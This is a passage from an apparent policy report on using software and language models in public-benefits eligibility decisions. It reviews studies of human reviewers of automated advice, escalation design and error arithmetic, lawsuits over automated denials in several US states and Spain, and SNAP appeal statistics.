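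An agency can avoid some of these problems by keeping a private test set. It could take 500 past cases, remove the names, include a good number that officials reversed on appeal, and have experienced staff confirm the right answers. It would then run the test every week and before any change to the model, the prompt or the rules. At two cents a case, the approximate price of GPT-5.4 in the Aethis study, each run would cost about $10. Most of the expense would be staff time to confirm the answers and update them when the law changes.

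Such a test would catch large changes in accuracy. If a model's error rate rose from 2% to 5%, errors in the test would rise from about 10 to about 25, which staff would notice. A rise from 2% to 2.5% would add only two or three errors and would probably look like chance, but in an agency with 10,000 determinations a month it would mean 50 more wrong decisions each month.

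## Studies of people who review automated advice

Software errors would matter less if an official reliably caught them before a notice went out. Agencies often promise this, and Michigan, for example, says that eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision. How well such checks work depends on the official's job. Some caseworkers must approve every output, while others receive only the cases that the software or the claimant escalates. Staff can also monitor a system's error rates and complaints without deciding individual cases. Nearly all the experiments concern people who see every output.

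### Advice from a chatbot of known accuracy

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial closest to eligibility work, run in Los Angeles in mid-2025. The researchers gave 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations 45 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules. The questions covered mistakes that government eligibility workers often make, and two quality control experts confirmed each answer. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere between 53% and 100%.

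The control group got 49% of the answers right. Participants who saw chatbot suggestions averaged 70%, and those whose chatbot was at least 96% accurate averaged 76%. But on the 35 questions that some participants saw with a wrong suggestion, the wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, from 38%.

The damage was greatest on easy questions. The last column of this table, calculated from the researchers' figures, gives the accuracy above which a chatbot helps on average.

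| Questions | Working alone | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Accuracy a chatbot needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

On an easy question, a correct suggestion adds about 10 points and a wrong one takes away about 45, so the chatbot must be right more than four times as often as it is wrong to help overall. This threshold is rough because only four questions were easy. The real chatbot that inspired the trial, made by the company Nava, got 85% of the multiple-choice questions right, and 76% of a sample that the researchers rewrote as open-ended questions.

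Participants could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04. Participants reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and this hardly varied with the chatbot's quality, so they accepted many wrong answers and rejected many right ones. On hard questions, even participants with a perfect chatbot scored only 65%.

These caseworkers advise clients on many programmes and do not decide cases. The researchers also asked them not to look anything up, so an eligibility worker with the manual open might catch more errors. A long queue might lead an eligibility worker to catch fewer. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, which summarises an evaluation of Nava's chatbot, reports that use of the chatbot tended to decline during a 14-week pilot.

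### Time pressure and stereotypes

Automation bias does not appear in every experiment. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on human oversight of benefits software, cites Dutch experiments by the public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc. Participants assessed teachers with the help of a prediction that contradicted other evidence. In the first experiment, they followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than a human expert's.

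The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. They did not find it in a third experiment, with civil servants. That experiment took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, and the researchers suspect the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

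If selective adherence occurs in a benefits office, reviewers could make decisions unfair even when the tool is fair, by correcting its mistakes for some groups more than others. An agency can check for this by comparing how often reviewers overrule the software for or against applicants in different groups.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reviews earlier studies and reports that complex tasks and time pressure may increase overreliance on software, while having to answer to others reduces it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted pathology, time pressure also increased the influence of the AI's estimate on the final judgement. More experienced participants relied on the estimate less, but the researchers warn that experience may also lead people to ignore accurate advice.

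### Trials in which people improved on the software

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that Colorado's unemployment agency let researchers run on real past claims. Eight adjudicators wrote follow-up questions to claimants and employers about why the claimant had quit a job. In alternate weeks, a language model drafted the questions for them. The trial produced 788 questionnaires. Adjudicators saved four seconds on average with the model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Quality reviewers who did not know which questionnaires had involved AI saw no overall improvement.

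The adjudicators did correct the model, however. They used its draft unedited only 22% of the time, and the reviewers clearly preferred the edited versions. The model also seemed to help the two adjudicators who said it often raised topics they would have missed. Their questionnaires were worse than their colleagues' without the model, but the gap disappeared when they used it.

Perhaps the most useful result is that reviewers preferred the questionnaires adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to the ones the agency had originally sent in the same cases, by 56% to 26%. The agency chose the participants, so they may have been better than average, or they may have taken more care because researchers were watching. But they had no backlog and could see the relevant facts on one screen. If that was the reason, an agency could improve its decisions considerably by giving staff more time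 and a better screen, with or without a model.

Child protection provides stronger evidence that people and an algorithm can do well together. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial (N = 4,681) in a US county where teams of about five social workers decide which reported families to investigate. For some families, chosen at random, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20. The score came from a model trained on past records and estimated how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. Workers were free to ignore it, and consulted it in at least 73% of decisions.

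Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams did not investigate more families overall. The teams did not simply pick the families with the highest scores. Their discussion notes suggest that the score saved them from searching for a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. They also knew what the caller had just reported, information the model did not have.

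Benefits caseworkers would need a similar advantage over the software. A caseworker who sees only the pay stub the software has already read can do little more than reread it, but if she can phone the claimant, she may learn that the job ended in March. Grimon and Mills think it may also have helped that the child-protection teams discussed each case together, whereas a benefits caseworker usually works alone.

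### Do oversight rules make faulty systems acceptable?

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), which Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban draw on heavily, reviews 41 such policies. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore do harm by making faulty software look acceptable and letting vendors and agencies avoid responsibility when it fails. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then review both before the agency could adopt the tool.

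The Los Angeles trial supports the first part of this argument, since participants followed bad chatbots about as often as good ones. The child-protection trial is the best evidence on the other side, but it compared workers who had an algorithm with workers who did not. It shows that a tool can help people who are already making the decisions, while Green asks whether adding people makes a bad algorithm safe. The algorithm in the trial predicted risk well. Grimon and Mills estimate that their teams did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but they had to simulate that comparison because letting the algorithm decide was neither legal nor practical.

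Green's point about incentives also applies when a trial has good results. An official who wants to buy a tool can cite human review as a safeguard whether or not anyone has tested that review. An agency can avoid this by first showing that the software is accurate enough to use, and then measuring what reviewers add. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, the lawyer who sued Arkansas over its home-care algorithm, likewise want agencies to ask first whether an algorithm is appropriate. They expect oversight costs to offset much of the efficiency agencies hope for.

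### "The caseworker decides" in a Dutch city

Human review can fail even when nobody is careless. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied Avola, a rule engine that caseworkers in a Dutch municipality use to assess welfare claims. According to the city's public register of algorithms, the caseworker has the final say. The researchers worked with eight people from the municipality, ombudsman offices and civil society groups to map how Avola is governed. They then applied a method from safety engineering that starts with a loss, such as a wrongful denial, and looks for the missing or mistaken actions that could cause it.

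In their first scenario, Avola receives out-of-date information about a claimant from a government database. The caseworker has to notice the error, but she believes the software is objective because it only applies the law. She may also be short of time, and if she disagrees with the software she may have to write a justification for quality staff to check. She agrees because it is easier, and the claimant loses a benefit he qualifies for.

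If he complains, the complaint goes to the caseworker who handled his case. The city also does not track error measures. Staff were asked in the city's impact assessment which ones it used, and they wrote that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". If 50 people complained about the same database fault, the city might treat them as 50 separate problems, and the developer would never hear that it needed fixing.

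These scenarios are hypothetical. The researchers found no evidence that the city had violated anyone's rights, and no caseworkers took part, so the researchers were partly guessing about the pressures caseworkers face. But the first scenario doesn't depend on Avola being a rule engine. With a language model, the caseworker would also have to check whether the software had read the documents correctly.

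### Choosing which cases to escalate

Approving thousands of mostly correct outputs encourages people to stop checking them, so an agency may prefer to send staff fewer cases and give them more time for each. It then has to decide which cases a person should review. Four triggers cover most of the cases that need review, but each misses some errors.

| Trigger | Invented example | Errors it can miss |
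|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcome | The software proposes to end a family's SNAP over a missing form | First awards that are too low |
| Conflicting evidence | A wage database lists a job that the claimant says has ended | Errors that no other record contradicts |
| Hardship | A claimant reports an eviction notice or has no food at home | Hardship that nobody reports |
| Claimant's request | A claimant asks for a person by phone, by letter or in a chat | Errors the claimant does not know about |

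The adverse-outcome trigger is the most important because a wrongful denial does the most harm and states have the least incentive to look for one. It should apply before the notice goes out and include procedural denials. In Texas, for example, a worker could phone before the death-matching bot ends the benefits of someone who is alive.

The conflicting-evidence trigger depends on the software detecting a conflict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that users of older automated systems, for example in aviation, overlooked problems that the system failed to flag. Running a language model several times and escalating the case when its answers differ can also miss errors, because a model can repeat the same mistake in every run, as Opus 4.6 did in the Aethis tests.

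Asking about hardship on the form is safer than relying on a model to detect distress. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a study of customer service at Alibaba, used a language model to label chats. The model's labels matched human labels more than 85% of the time, but it missed mild frustration in questions about failed promotions that people with experience of the work recognised.

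A claimant should be able to ask for a person without giving a reason. The request should not count as an appeal or reduce the time allowed for one, and the agency should take no adverse action until someone has looked at the case.

### Authority, time and information

The reviewer must be able to change the outcome herself. In SNAP she will usually have to be a merit-system employee. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want agencies to state whether staff can overrule the software completely or only adjust its result within a margin. A sensible rule would let a caseworker reverse a proposed denial on her own and require a second signature only when she wants to change an approval to a denial.

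They also want staff to have enough time, and staffing to grow with the number of automated decisions. If the agency can't keep up, they suggest it consider presuming people eligible until someone reviews the case. This protects families from a backlog, but it could leave some with an overpayment to repay. An agency that does this should try to waive repayment, which may require a change in the law.

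The caseworker should see the original pay stub as well as the software's reading of it. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite an experiment in which wrong advice from software had less influence on people who had made their own judgement first. For proposed denials, the screen could therefore hide the software's answer until the caseworker has entered their own. This takes longer, so it is hard to justify for routine approvals.

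Reviewers also need to know how often the software is wrong on the kind of case in front of them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public. The cadets changed their answers much less often, and they responded more to signs of reliability, such as error rates and testing, than to whether the advice came from AI or a person. Training may explain this. General warnings are less promising because, as Gosciak and colleagues caution, they can also reduce trust in correct advice.

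Finally, the agency should log every review, including those in which the caseworker agreed with the automated advice. The log should contain the output and human actions already in the decision record, plus the time the caseworker took and the result of any appeal. The Avola analysis describes an incentive to agree, which the agency can remove by asking for one sentence of explanation whether the caseworker agrees or disagrees.

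### An example with 10,000 cases

Suppose an agency's software handles 10,000 cases a month and gets 5% of them wrong, which is 500 errors. Escalation captures 60% of the errors, or 300, and reviewers catch half of those. They correct 150 errors, and 350 households still get a wrong decision. In general:

errors left = cases × error rate × (1 − share escalated × share caught)

| Change | Errors made | Corrected | Left |
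|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 150 | 350 |
| Escalation captures 80% of errors | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| Reviewers catch 70% of escalated errors | 500 | 210 | 290 |
| Both of these changes | 500 | 280 | 220 |
| Software makes half as many errors | 250 | 75 | 175 |

Raising the share of escalated errors that reviewers catch by one percentage point corrects three more errors, while raising the share of errors escalated by one point corrects 2.5 more. Halving the software's error rate helps most, even though reviewers then correct only 75 errors. An agency that judged its reviewers by the number of corrections would think they had become worse.

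Suppose also that the agency escalates 2,000 cases to find those 300 errors. Reviewers will wrongly change some of the 1,700 correct decisions. If they change 2% of them, they create 34 new errors. At about 9%, they would create as many errors as they correct.

Reviewing 2,000 cases a month for 30 minutes each takes 1,000 hours. If the agency escalates 4,000 cases to capture 80% of the errors but hires nobody, each case gets 15 minutes. If hurried reviewers then catch only 35% of the 400 errors in those cases, they correct 140, which is fewer than before. An agency that wants to escalate more cases therefore needs to hire reviewers first.

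The 50% catch rate may well be too high. When the Los Angeles caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, they chose the right answer about 20% of the time. At that rate, reviewers would correct 60 of the 500 errors. Most of the questions the caseworkers answered were hard, and they had no case file, so reviewers with better information might do much better. Nobody has tested this on live benefit decisions.

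### Supervising the whole system

Correcting cases one by one is an inefficient way to fix a recurring error. Suppose 100 of the 500 errors come from one outdated income limit. With the original figures, reviewers correct 30 of them and must do so again every month. If a supervisor sees the same reason 30 times in the override log and has the limit updated, all 100 errors stop. Dated policy versions then let the agency find the households it wrongly denied in earlier months.

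Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban give the example of a tool that regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need. They say someone with the authority to change the tool should do so, rather than leave caseworkers to adjust each case. They also recommend using dashboards that show, for instance, a sudden rise in notices about one issue, and investigating if caseworkers suddenly stop overruling the software.

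A low override rate can mean that the software is good or that reviewers have stopped checking. The agency can find out which by adding copies of old cases with known errors to the reviewers' queue, with no real household attached. If reviewers correct 25 of 50 such copies, they are catching half.

A random sample of cases that nobody escalated would show how many errors the triggers miss. In the example, 200 errors remain among the 8,000 unescalated cases, or one in 40. If experienced staff decided 400 of these cases afresh, they would expect to find about ten errors. At 30 minutes a case, the check would add 200 hours to the 1,000 that reviewers already spend.

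The agency would need to repeat both checks, because the trials provide little evidence about how reviewers behave over time. The Los Angeles caseworkers answered one set of 45 questions, and Colorado asked its adjudicators for at least five weeks. Neither trial followed cases through to a final decision, so they can't show whether fewer eligible people lost benefits. They also can't show whether a caseworker who has seen a year of mostly correct outputs would still notice a wrong one.

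## Court cases over automated denials

None of these trials tracked what happened to people who wrongly lost benefits. Lawsuits start with those people, and can force an agency to disclose its formula and its officials to testify under oath. The systems in the cases below ran on written rules or fairly simple formulas, and none used a language model.

### Arkansas and a formula nobody had checked

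Arkansas pays aides to help disabled and frail older people at home. A nurse used to decide how many hours each person needed, often up to 56 a week. In January 2016 the state replaced the nurse's decision with a formula that used about 60 facts from an assessment to put each person in a tier with fixed hours. Chief Judge Smith wrote in *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), a later federal appeal, that almost half the people in the programme lost services. Seven of them brought the state case, *Ledgerwood*. They alleged an average cut of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. Midpage, a legal research site, lists going without food and lying in soiled clothing among the effects.

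The main errors emerged in an earlier federal case. Kevin De Liban, the plaintiffs' lawyer, asked the formula's designer, Brant Fries, to work out one woman's tier from her assessment. After Fries tried, a lawyer for the state admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation. The vendor had installed a version that ignored diabetes, which reduced care for about 19% of recipients. It had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which affected hundreds more. Fries disputes that the diabetes omission was an error, since New York uses the same version. But nobody at the Arkansas agency had noticed which version it was running, and an ordinary appeal would probably not have revealed it. At one point, only nine of 196 people who appealed had won.

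In November 2016 the federal judge ordered the state to write plain notices that explained each cut and cited specifics of the formula and the person's health. The issue in *Ledgerwood* was narrower: the state had not told the public, when it proposed its new rules, that a formula would replace the nurses. On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using the formula for anyone until it adopted the rule properly, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services.

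Legislators approved an emergency rule for the formula later that week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). A court then held the department in contempt, but the state's supreme court overturned that order. Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented, writing that the department appeared to have circumvented the May ruling, the Democrat-Gazette reported. Federal officials had meanwhile told the state that it could not return to nurses' discretion, according to the Democrat-Gazette.

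The May ruling therefore did not settle how many hours anyone should get. A replacement tool took effect in January 2019, and three people sued after the state cut off their care for two to three months while their appeals were pending. The state called the cutoffs a mistake, and Smith and two colleagues let the case proceed.

### Tennessee, Texas and the missing categories

Tennessee's Medicaid programme, TennCare, covers about 1.7 million people in dozens of categories. Someone who fails the test for one may qualify under another, so the agency has to check them all. Since 2019 a rule engine from the consulting firm Deloitte has done much of this checking, often overnight and without human involvement. In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee held after a five-day trial that programming errors and design defects had kept the software from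 consistently considering every category.

Michael Hill belonged in a category for adults disabled before the age of 22, which does not count Social Security income. When TennCare moved his data into the new system, it put him in a category that excludes only part of that income, and the software found him over the limit. The May 2019 notice did not name the category or the rule. TennCare put him in the right category in April 2020, after repeated appeals by his sister and a legal aid group.

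Every notice contained the sentence "Before we made our decision we looked at you for different kinds of coverage." Hill's sister took it to mean that TennCare had considered the category he belonged in. The software inserted the sentence whether or not the check had worked, and the judge ruled that such statements were misleading.

The move had also merged DiJuana Davis's family with another that had the same case number. TennCare mailed its requests for information to the wrong address, got no reply, and ended coverage for her and her five children. She had to forgo surgery that TennCare had already approved. TennCare could not tell which other families it had mixed up, and relied on them to appeal or reapply.

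Until December 2022, termination notices cited a 95-page compendium of rules instead of the specific rule. More than 179,000 people received these defective notices, though many of them may have been ineligible. Kimberly Hagan, the official with the final say over the software's design, admitted that federal law required a specific citation, but testified that other system changes had seemed more urgent.

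TennCare also closed appeals that did not identify a mistake of fact. Carlissa Caudill, who has advanced lung disease, received a federal disability payment that made her automatically eligible. TennCare mishandled her federal data, which she could not see, and wrote that she was in no covered group. It asked her what mistake it had made and closed her appeal when it did not get the facts it wanted. She lost coverage for two months and avoided treatment.

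The programme's director attributed the errors to inaccurate data, worker error or some other defect, according to the National Center for Law and Economic Justice's *Federal court*. With proper decision records, TennCare could have identified the cause in each case. The plaintiffs won at least partly on ten of 15 issues but lost on others, including the one about deciding appeals within 90 days. The ruling covered only liability, and the same court's *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (2024) confirmed that September that the ruling was neither final nor appealable.

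Deloitte also built the Texas system. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion article, describes Robert Austin, who was living in a car in El Paso with his daughter in late 2022. Texas denied them food aid, cash assistance and Medicaid although they qualified, and nobody he reached by phone could explain why. Legal aid lawyers traced the denials to the software, which they said had wrongly refused thousands of people. Texas Dentists for Medicaid Reform's *Judge Rules Thousands Illegally Booted off Tennessee Medicaid by Deloitte System* calls the Texas and Tennessee systems similar. This similarity is a reason to look for the same faults in Texas, but there appears to be no comparable judgment in that state, and it has not had to answer the claims at a trial.

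### Florida's notices without figures

The main ruling of 2026 concerned the letters that Florida's computer system produces. Letters ending someone's Medicaid because of income did not explain what income the state had counted or what limit applied, according to *Florida Medicaid Class Action* (2026) by the Florida Health Justice Project, which represented the plaintiffs. According to the group's fact sheet, *FHJP Court Victory* (2026), officials argued that the Constitution did not require these details because the public is presumed to know the law and people could ask a call centre or local office.

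In January Judge Marcia Morales Howard ruled in a 273-page decision that Florida's Medicaid termination letters violated federal law. She gave the state two months to send proper notices to about 500,000 people, according to WLRN's *Court rules Florida Medicaid termination letters fly in face of federal law* (2026). In February the state asked for a pause, citing the "extraordinary costs" of writing to over a million people (Minsky, 2026, *Florida Cites Costs In Seeking Pause On Medicaid Injunction*). A federal appeals court upheld the decision on 4 November, according to the National Health Law Program's *Chianne D. et al v. Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida*.

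A lawyer for the National Health Law Program, which also represented the plaintiffs, said the state had known about the problem for years and blamed the cost of changing the software. The cost was for adding the income and the limit to a letter, and the state already used both numbers because a caseworker or rule engine can't make the decision without them.

Before Florida's case, according to Smith, judges in Alaska, North Carolina and Illinois had sided, at least provisionally, with people whose home care had been cut without explanation. Most of those cuts came from a scoring or assessment system.

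### Secret scoring in Idaho and Spain

Idaho pays for services that let about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities live outside institutions. An assessor records each person's needs, and a spreadsheet uses the answers to calculate an annual budget by adding to or subtracting from a starting amount. For one woman, the spreadsheet started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, giving $30,167.94 before further adjustments.

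In July 2011 Idaho changed the amounts it used to calculate benefit budgets. Many budgets fell, but the notices gave only the new total, according to Midpage. The ACLU of Idaho's *Class Action Complaint*, which opened the case in 2012, alleged that budgets were cut by up to 42% and that the state considered its method secret.

The plaintiffs' lawyers eventually obtained the data behind the formula. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), Judge Lynn Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho described what they found. The state had started with 3,512 records and used 733 of them, about a fifth. It had dropped most of the others because they were wrong or incomplete, including one that showed a budget of $24 million. The state estimated that the formula gave up to 15% of participants too little, or as many as 540 people, but nobody had counted the actual number. Officials had meant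 to test the formula regularly, but their lawyers advised them to stop during the case.

The state had once let staff reconsider budgets by hand, and staff raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. Abolishing this step therefore removed a check that had often changed the result. The 62% isn't an error rate for the whole programme, since people with adequate budgets had little reason to ask for reconsideration.

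Much of a participant's budget depended on scores from a copyrighted booklet, and a few points could change that budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at some of the questions and answers, but could not copy them or use the booklet at a hearing. The publisher feared financial loss and coaching. Winmill held that the ban violated due process because nobody could prove a scoring error without the scores. He suggested disclosing only the relevant pages, under a confidentiality order.

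An earlier order had restored the old budgets. Winmill now told the state to draw up plans to test the formula regularly, define its standard for raising a budget, and find each participant a competent helper for appeals. A partial settlement also let the public inspect the budget method. But Idaho still has no fair replacement for it, according to the ACLU of Idaho's page on *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the process.

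In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, access to the source code of BOSCO. BOSCO is rule-based software that checks whether households qualify for a discount on electricity. Civio had asked for the code after finding that BOSCO was turning away some eligible people. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and lower courts agreed. The Supreme Court held that neither objection automatically outweighs the public's interest in checking software that affects social rights.

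Access to source code lets an outside expert find a missing rule that harms many households at once. A single household instead needs the facts the software used about it, and Winmill's approach serves that need better.

### Michigan's automated accusations

Michigan used its MiDAS software to accuse about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015. The software compared claims with employers' records, and could spread a worker's earnings evenly across a 13-week quarter. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in October and November, lost the job, and truthfully reported no earnings in December. Averaged over the quarter, those earnings come to $500 a week, so the December claim looks false. MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked, and recorded fraud if they didn't answer.

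The state demanded the money back with penalties of up to four times the amount. It could not identify an official who had considered whether the person meant to deceive, which is what separates fraud from a mistake. More than 1,000 of the accused declared bankruptcy, according to Michigan Public.

The Contrarian repeats the commonly quoted figure that 93% of the accusations were wrong. That figure comes from the state's first review, which covered about 22,000 accusations that the software had made alone. A fuller review in 2017 found that 85% of such accusations were wrong, as were 44% of those in which an employee had taken some part. The two groups of cases may have differed, but the 44% error rate gives an agency little reason to rely on staff to catch errors like these.

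Claimants sued in federal court in 2015 and settled in 2017, the year the legislature changed the law. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman* that people could recover damages for violations of the state constitution, and in 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement. The settlement covered 3,000 people, according to Michigan Public, so the average was less than $7,000 each before any legal fees.

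### Which cases reach a judge

The main ruling came more than two years after the harm began in Arkansas, nearly three in Florida, nearly five in Idaho, more than five in Tennessee and almost nine in Michigan. Temporary orders protected some plaintiffs in Arkansas and Idaho sooner.

Some people can't get a ruling because federal courts can generally order state officials to stop a continuing violation but not to make up for a past one. In August 2025 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a Nebraska woman's suit over her Medicaid termination notice because she had not alleged an ongoing violation, according to ElderLawAnswers' *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim*. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2026 (SCOTUSblog, *Filyaw v. Corsi*). The same appeals court had allowed the Arkansas suit in *Elder* because the state would reassess those plaintiffs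 every year. In that court's seven states, people who have already lost Medicaid may therefore find it harder to sue in federal court than people still enrolled.

Lawyers choose cases with strong evidence of failure, so the judgments show how systems fail but not how often. They leave out states whose software works well and states whose errors go unnoticed.

*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) offers a partial check by comparing six systems, including only MiDAS from the cases above. The others detect unemployment fraud in New York, assign Medicaid patients to health plans in Illinois, direct help to prevent homelessness in Los Angeles County, score child-protection reports in Pennsylvania's Allegheny County, and guide support for young people leaving foster care in Washington State.

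New York's system resembles Michigan's. The state labour department could find fraud without proving intent, and claimants struggled to reach a person. The department claimed to have prevented more than $36 billion in fraud, but could not document the figure for state auditors. The auditors could not force changes, and the state senate never voted on a bill on the subject. Similar faults can evidently persist where no court has stepped in.

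The systems in Los Angeles and Washington offer help and do not take benefits away, so Dedyaev found nothing to appeal. The pattern seems to depend on whether a system can impose an adverse action. Dedyaev goes further and says the deciding factor is who is harmed by a wrong flag. But people the Los Angeles model overlooks are also harmed by its error, and they get no notice.

The comparison only weakly supports any general rule. Dedyaev did all the coding alone, from documents that are more plentiful for systems that have caused a public fight, and only two of the systems issue fraud findings. According to the paper, turning MiDAS off took nine years, although its own timeline shows the automated accusations ending in 2015. Much of the later litigation was about compensation.

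### What carries over to language models

Florida's letters would have been just as unlawful if a language model had written them. Tennessee's stock sentence about checking other kinds of coverage is a particular warning, because a model can easily write that someone checked something when nobody did. An agency should allow such a sentence in a notice only if the decision record shows that the check took place.

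Finding the error would be harder. The lawyers in these cases relied on software that was fixed and that an expert could read.

| What exposed the error | What it revealed | What a lawyer would need if a language model had decided |
|---|---|---|
| Working out one person's result by hand | Arkansas was running a version without diabetes | The stored prompt, documents and output, because a rerun may differ |
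| The data behind the formula | Idaho had used a fifth of its records | The agency's test cases and results, because the vendor's training data will rarely be available |
| Tracing one family's case through the system | Tennessee had merged two households | A log of every record the model could open |
| The program's rules | A missing or wrong rule, which is what Civio sought in BOSCO | The instructions and policy text the model received, because its internal numbers do not read as rules |

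Vendors will probably object to disclosing some of this, as the publisher did in Idaho. Winmill's solution of limited, confidential access would work well for prompts and logs. A claimant rarely needs to see the whole model, but she does need to see its input and output in her case.

Class actions may also be harder to bring over a model's errors. A missing line of code affects everyone in the same position alike, which let thousands of Tennesseans sue together over shared questions. A model might misread one family's pay stub and read the next one correctly, so the state could argue that every error is individual. Claimants could still sue together over anything the agency did the same way for everyone, such as using a defective notice template or never testing the model.

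## What appeal and correction records show

Most people who wrongly lose benefits never go to court. Those who object usually ask for a fair hearing or some other review, and agencies count the outcomes. Unlike lawsuits, these counts cover everyday decisions. They do not separate decisions made by software from those made by caseworkers, so they describe the appeal system that an AI tool would join and are not evidence for or against AI.

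### Faulty denials in SNAP

The federal reviews that Ho and colleagues cited found at least one fault in 44.5% of SNAP denials, terminations and suspensions in fiscal 2023, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*. Reviewers judged the decision itself inaccurate in 17% of cases. They also found that 18% of notices were inaccurate and 15% were not specific, clear or understandable. The state sent no notice in 7% of cases.

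The 17% differs from the share of refused households that qualified. If a state refuses someone for missing an interview that it never properly announced, the refusal is presumably wrong even if the person earns too much for SNAP. The 17% also leaves out eligible people whom the state correctly refused under the rules because they did not send a document.

The case and procedural error rate for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) was 23% in 2016 and 34% in 2019. In fiscal 2024 it was 43.81%, and state rates ranged from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia (USDA Food and Nutrition Service, *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*, 2025). Figures that states had reported by August 2025 suggest a slightly lower rate for fiscal 2025 (North Carolina Department of Health and Human Services, *State-Reported Case and Procedural Error Rate Summary*, 2025).

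### Few hearings, and very uneven results

States held about 39,500 SNAP fair hearings in fiscal 2023, and officials reversed the agency's decision in 12,496 of them, or 32%. These totals, from USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program State Activity Report* (2025), leave out New York, Pennsylvania and Wyoming. In fiscal 2022 the share was 40%. States review about 21.1 million initial applications a year, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *0584-0064 Burden Narrative*, so there is roughly one hearing for every 500 applications. Hearings on refused applications are rarer than that, because some hearings concern renewals or benefit cuts.

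More people ask for a hearing than get one. Under the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *FNS-366B Instructions*, states report withdrawn requests separately and count people who did not turn up among them. Presumably some people withdrew because a caseworker had fixed the mistake, and others missed the hearing because they couldn't get time off work. The form combines both groups in one number, so that number can't show whether the early stages of an appeal work.

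The results differ enormously between states. This table sets the 2023 hearings beside the 2024 rate of faulty denials, terminations and suspensions.

| State | Hearings held | Share reversed | Faulty denials, terminations and suspensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 2,560 | 73% | 29% |
| Georgia | 107 | 51% | 82% |
| Tennessee | 7,368 | 10% | 58% |
| Indiana | 997 | 0.6% | 40% |

Georgia had the worst rate in the country and more than 760,000 households on SNAP, yet held 107 hearings in a year. Indiana's hearing officials reversed six of 997 decisions. They may still have been fair, because many of the faults that federal reviewers count are in the notice and would not change the outcome, and an agency that concedes its weak cases early will win most of the rest. But reversal rates alone would suggest that Indiana made almost no mistakes and that Arizona was the worst of the four.

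### Why the share of appeals won is not an error rate

People who appeal are not a random sample of those denied benefits. Suppose an agency issues 100,000 denials, 10,000 of them wrong. Of the people wrongly denied, 3% appeal, and 80% of those win. Of the other 90,000, 1% appeal, and 5% of those win, perhaps because they bring new evidence.

That gives 300 appeals from wrongly denied people, of which 240 succeed, and 900 from the rest, of which 45 succeed. In total, 285 of 1,200 appeals succeed, or 24%, while the real error rate is 10%. The appeals correct 240 of the 10,000 errors, or 2.4%, leaving 9,760 households with the wrong decision.

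The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Wrong denials | Appeals | Won | Share won | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1,200 | 285 | 24% | 2.4% |
| Twice as many errors | 20,000 | 1,400 | 520 | 37% | 2.4% |
| Clearer notices: 12% of wrongly denied people appeal | 10,000 | 2,100 | 1,005 | 48% | 9.6% |
| Everyone is half as likely to appeal | 10,000 | 600 | 143 | 24% | 1.2% |

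With clearer notices, the agency loses twice the share of its appeals, although it makes no more mistakes than before and corrects four times as many. A manager who treated a high reversal rate as a sign of bad decisions would be tempted to go back to the vague letters. In the last row, half as many families get their benefits back, but the share of appeals won stays the same.

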